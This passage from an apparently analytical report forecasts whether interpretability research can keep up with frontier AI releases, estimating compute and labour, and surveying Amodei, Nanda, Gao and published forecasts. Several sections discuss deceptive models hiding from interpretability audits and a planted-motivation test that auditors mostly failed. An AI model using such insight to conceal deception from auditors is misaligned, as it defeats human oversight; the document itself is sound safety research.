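Models replace each other quickly. Using scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that the median gap between large steps at the frontier has been about 3.5 months since November 2025. Major labs released about the same number of models each month over that period. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that two labs were speeding up their releases and three weren't. The 3.5-month gap is measured across all labs, so a single lab usually goes longer between its own large steps, though it may also release smaller updates that need checking.

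Training the dictionary can use up most of that time. If the interpretability team's chips work as efficiently as the ones that trained the model, then

dictionary training time = pretraining time × compute ratio ÷ the team's share of the chips

Suppose pretraining takes six months, training a dictionary takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the interpretability team has 2% of the chips. The team would need three months to train the dictionary, which leaves two weeks for analysis. If the dictionary took 8.5% as much compute, training it would take more than two years, and the team would need about 20% of the chips to finish in two and a half months. A team could therefore have the budget for a dictionary and still finish it too late.

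A lab could start earlier by training dictionaries on a half-finished version of the model and adapting them once the model is finished. If adapting them took a tenth of the compute, the three months would shrink to nine days. Linear probes avoid the problem almost entirely because they take minutes to train. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them because they are simple.

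The analysis itself takes people's time. A team of 20 working for 3.5 months has about 10,500 hours. If each attribution graph takes two hours and a quarter of them give useful insight, the team could explain about 1,300 short prompts. If long chains of reasoning take 200 hours each, the team could explain about 13 of them at the same success rate.

The next table estimates how much labour the whole field will have at the end of 2030, with today's human labour set to 1. It assumes the number of researchers grows by 26% a year, or by 15% in the cautious case, where a shortage of supervisors holds back the field. It also assumes each researcher will have nine agent-years of help a year, about the level estimated earlier for OpenAI. It applies the same discounts as before for failed work, lower value and checking time.

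| | Cautious | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Research agents, after the discount | 0 | 2.3 | 13 |
| Total | 1.7 | 4.8 | 16 |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the agents. The central case is also less favorable than it looks, because researchers would spend 90% of their time checking agents' work. At today's list prices, the agents would cost about $4 million per researcher a year, which only the large labs could afford.

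Whether this is enough depends on how much work each model takes. If the interval between models halves and each one takes twice as much work, the field needs four times today's labour. The central case provides that, but the cautious case falls short by a factor of 2.3. If each model instead takes ten times as much work, perhaps because its reasoning is much longer, the field needs 20 times today's labour. The central case then falls short by a factor of about four, and even the optimistic case isn't quite enough. A halved interval is plausible, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as before.

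### What it would take to close the gaps

An efficiency breakthrough could close some of these gaps. The table shows how large it would have to be, assuming the interpretability team spends its whole compute allocation on dictionaries.

| Goal for the end of 2030 | Efficiency gain needed |
|---|---|
| Lab holds coverage constant at a ratio of 8.5%, with 2% of research compute | None |
| The same, with 0.2% of research compute | 4-fold |
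| Lab needs dictionaries 116 times as wide, with 2% of research compute | 9-fold |
| The same, with 0.2% of research compute | 90-fold |
| Outside group keeps up with the cost of frontier dictionaries | 50-fold |
| Lab trains dictionaries at a ratio of 8.5% in 2.5 months on 2% of the chips | 10-fold |
| Researchers analyse models that take ten times the work in half the time (central case) | 4-fold, in labour |
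| Dictionaries go from about 1% coverage to a billion features, at today's model size | 1,500-fold to 7,000-fold |

Sparse kernels, Switch SAEs and lower precision might together reduce compute by a factor of 70, if the savings hold up at larger scale and don't overlap. That would be enough for most of the compute rows, but not for full coverage. Labs that already use sparse kernels would save less.

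A different kind of breakthrough would be a model that is interpretable from the start. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, from Guide Labs, describes models that must route their predictions through concepts people can understand. The company reports that this adds a small constant overhead and that performance improves with scale as usual. If that held at the frontier, the cost problem would largely disappear. But the largest of these models is much smaller than a frontier model, and knowing which concepts led to a word doesn't necessarily explain how the model arrived at those concepts.

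OpenAI's sparse networks probably take too much compute to replace frontier models, but Gao and colleagues hope to learn general principles from one fully interpretable model of moderate size. Compute ratios can't measure the value of those principles.

### Amodei's race

Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and thinks interpretability can win it. He expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and would have bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. If both arrived at their earliest dates, powerful AI would come three or four years before the MRI.

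Amodei proposes several ways to narrow this gap. More researchers could join the field, governments could require companies to disclose how they test models, and export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even the whole lead would cover only part of the three or four years. But Amodei also argues that each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems, so more investment would help even if interpretability doesn't catch up in time.

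In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That year is now weeks away, and the goal isn't in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in October. The closest commitment was to use interpretability in alignment assessments by October 1, 2026, in a way that adds meaningful information beyond behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company was highly confident of achieving the other parts of these assessments but only moderately confident of achieving the interpretability parts. One reason was that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before its release.

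Anthropic retired the goal on October 19 and hasn't yet set a replacement. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It also reported that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. This is progress in using interpretability, but interpretability is still a long way from reliably detecting most problems. In the planted-motivation test described earlier, auditors with the best interpretability tool failed more than four times out of five.

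AI capabilities have advanced roughly as Amodei feared. Anthropic considers it plausible that, from early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including AI.

### Nanda's case for partial aims

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* explains why Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda argues that the usual case for interpretability, that a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal workings, holds it to a lower standard than other methods. Superposition and errors in the tools also prevent confident conclusions, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything, so an auditor who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one.

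Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doesn't expect any single method to reach that against a superintelligent system, so he favours a portfolio in which interpretability makes different mistakes from the other checks. Suppose each check catches 70% of deceptive models. Two checks that fail independently catch 91%, and six catch 99.9%. If every check misses the same models, six still catch only 70%. In this view, a modest tool that fails in different ways from existing tests can be more useful than a slightly better version of one of them.

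In the most direct reply, a commenter on Nanda's post argued that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter answered that existing explanations account for closer to 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address. Many small unexplained heuristics could also combine in unexpected ways. A third argued that auditors may only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next, which would take much less understanding. That works only if they can measure deception well enough to see the trend.

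Nanda and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research strategy. They consider AGI within two to five years likely enough to value work that pays off in that period, and they see no sign that the remaining error in dictionaries is going away. To keep pace under their approach, a lab would need tools that solve specific problems with each new model, rather than constant coverage. Such tools can take very little compute.

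### Ideas or access as the limit

Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse networks at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's argument suggests that better ideas and stricter tests matter more than the volume of research. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Progress would mean passing steadily stricter tests, but researchers have little incentive to try because the results look no more impressive than earlier ones.

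Gao's evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. A well-known 2022 explanation of one small behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The sparse networks perform behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As Gao acknowledges, the comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers built the sparse networks to be interpretable. Gao hopes researchers could learn from a fully understood model at the level of GPT-1 how to build the next one. If so, forecasters should track the size of the largest fully understood model more closely than the number of features in dictionaries.

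One commenter replied that nobody can fully understand a model that has absorbed so much detail about the world. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter still wanted ambitious work in the portfolio, because it may carry over better to very different future systems.

Access to models could be the main limit, because outside researchers can't study a closed model's internals however much funding they have, and its unusual behaviour may not occur in an open model. One counterargument is that open models are only a few months behind and good tools for studying them are free. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone generate attribution graphs for open models. But its first examples used models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, so outside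 groups would still need compute and engineers to apply it to larger ones. Access probably matters more for investigating a particular frontier model than for developing methods.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* takes the most hopeful position, arguing that researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are widely deployed. Its reasons include the interpretable circuits and regular structure that researchers have found in networks. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view because it sells interpretability tools. The existence of structure also doesn't show how long researchers will take to map it.

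### Published forecasts and surveys

Few people have published numerical forecasts for interpretability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 could know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of the 912 who answered, 20% gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", defined as 10% to 40%. On a related question about 2043, the median answer was even odds that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Both questions concern systems that explain themselves to users, so auditors with special tools could do better.

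Manifold's small prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) tracked 200 open problems that Nanda had listed in December 2022. Despite its title, it counted problems that someone had worked on, whether or not they were solved. The list showed existing work on 12 problems in July 2023, and the market resolved at 14%, or 28 problems, for work up to the end of 2024. The count depended on people keeping the list up to date, so it gives only weak evidence about the pace of research.

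Forecasts about automation matter more for 2030. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives a 66% range of 2027 to 2030 for AI systems that can do open-ended interpretability research, such as developing new approaches. It assumes that this research requires handling tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI systems can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days. Going from 40 to 1,000 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or 1.3 to 3.2 years, so much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how hard the research is. If such systems arrive by 2029, the labour estimates above for 2030 could be far too low. Nanda makes an exception for the same possibility, and doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AGIs would achieve in interpretability research.

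*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The post scores five areas of safety, including interpretability, and five areas of capabilities on several factors, such as how much companies want to automate them, and combines the scores using weights the author chose. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers not to put much weight on the conclusions. The author also thinks labs could change the order by building benchmarks for safety research and giving safety researchers access to new models first.
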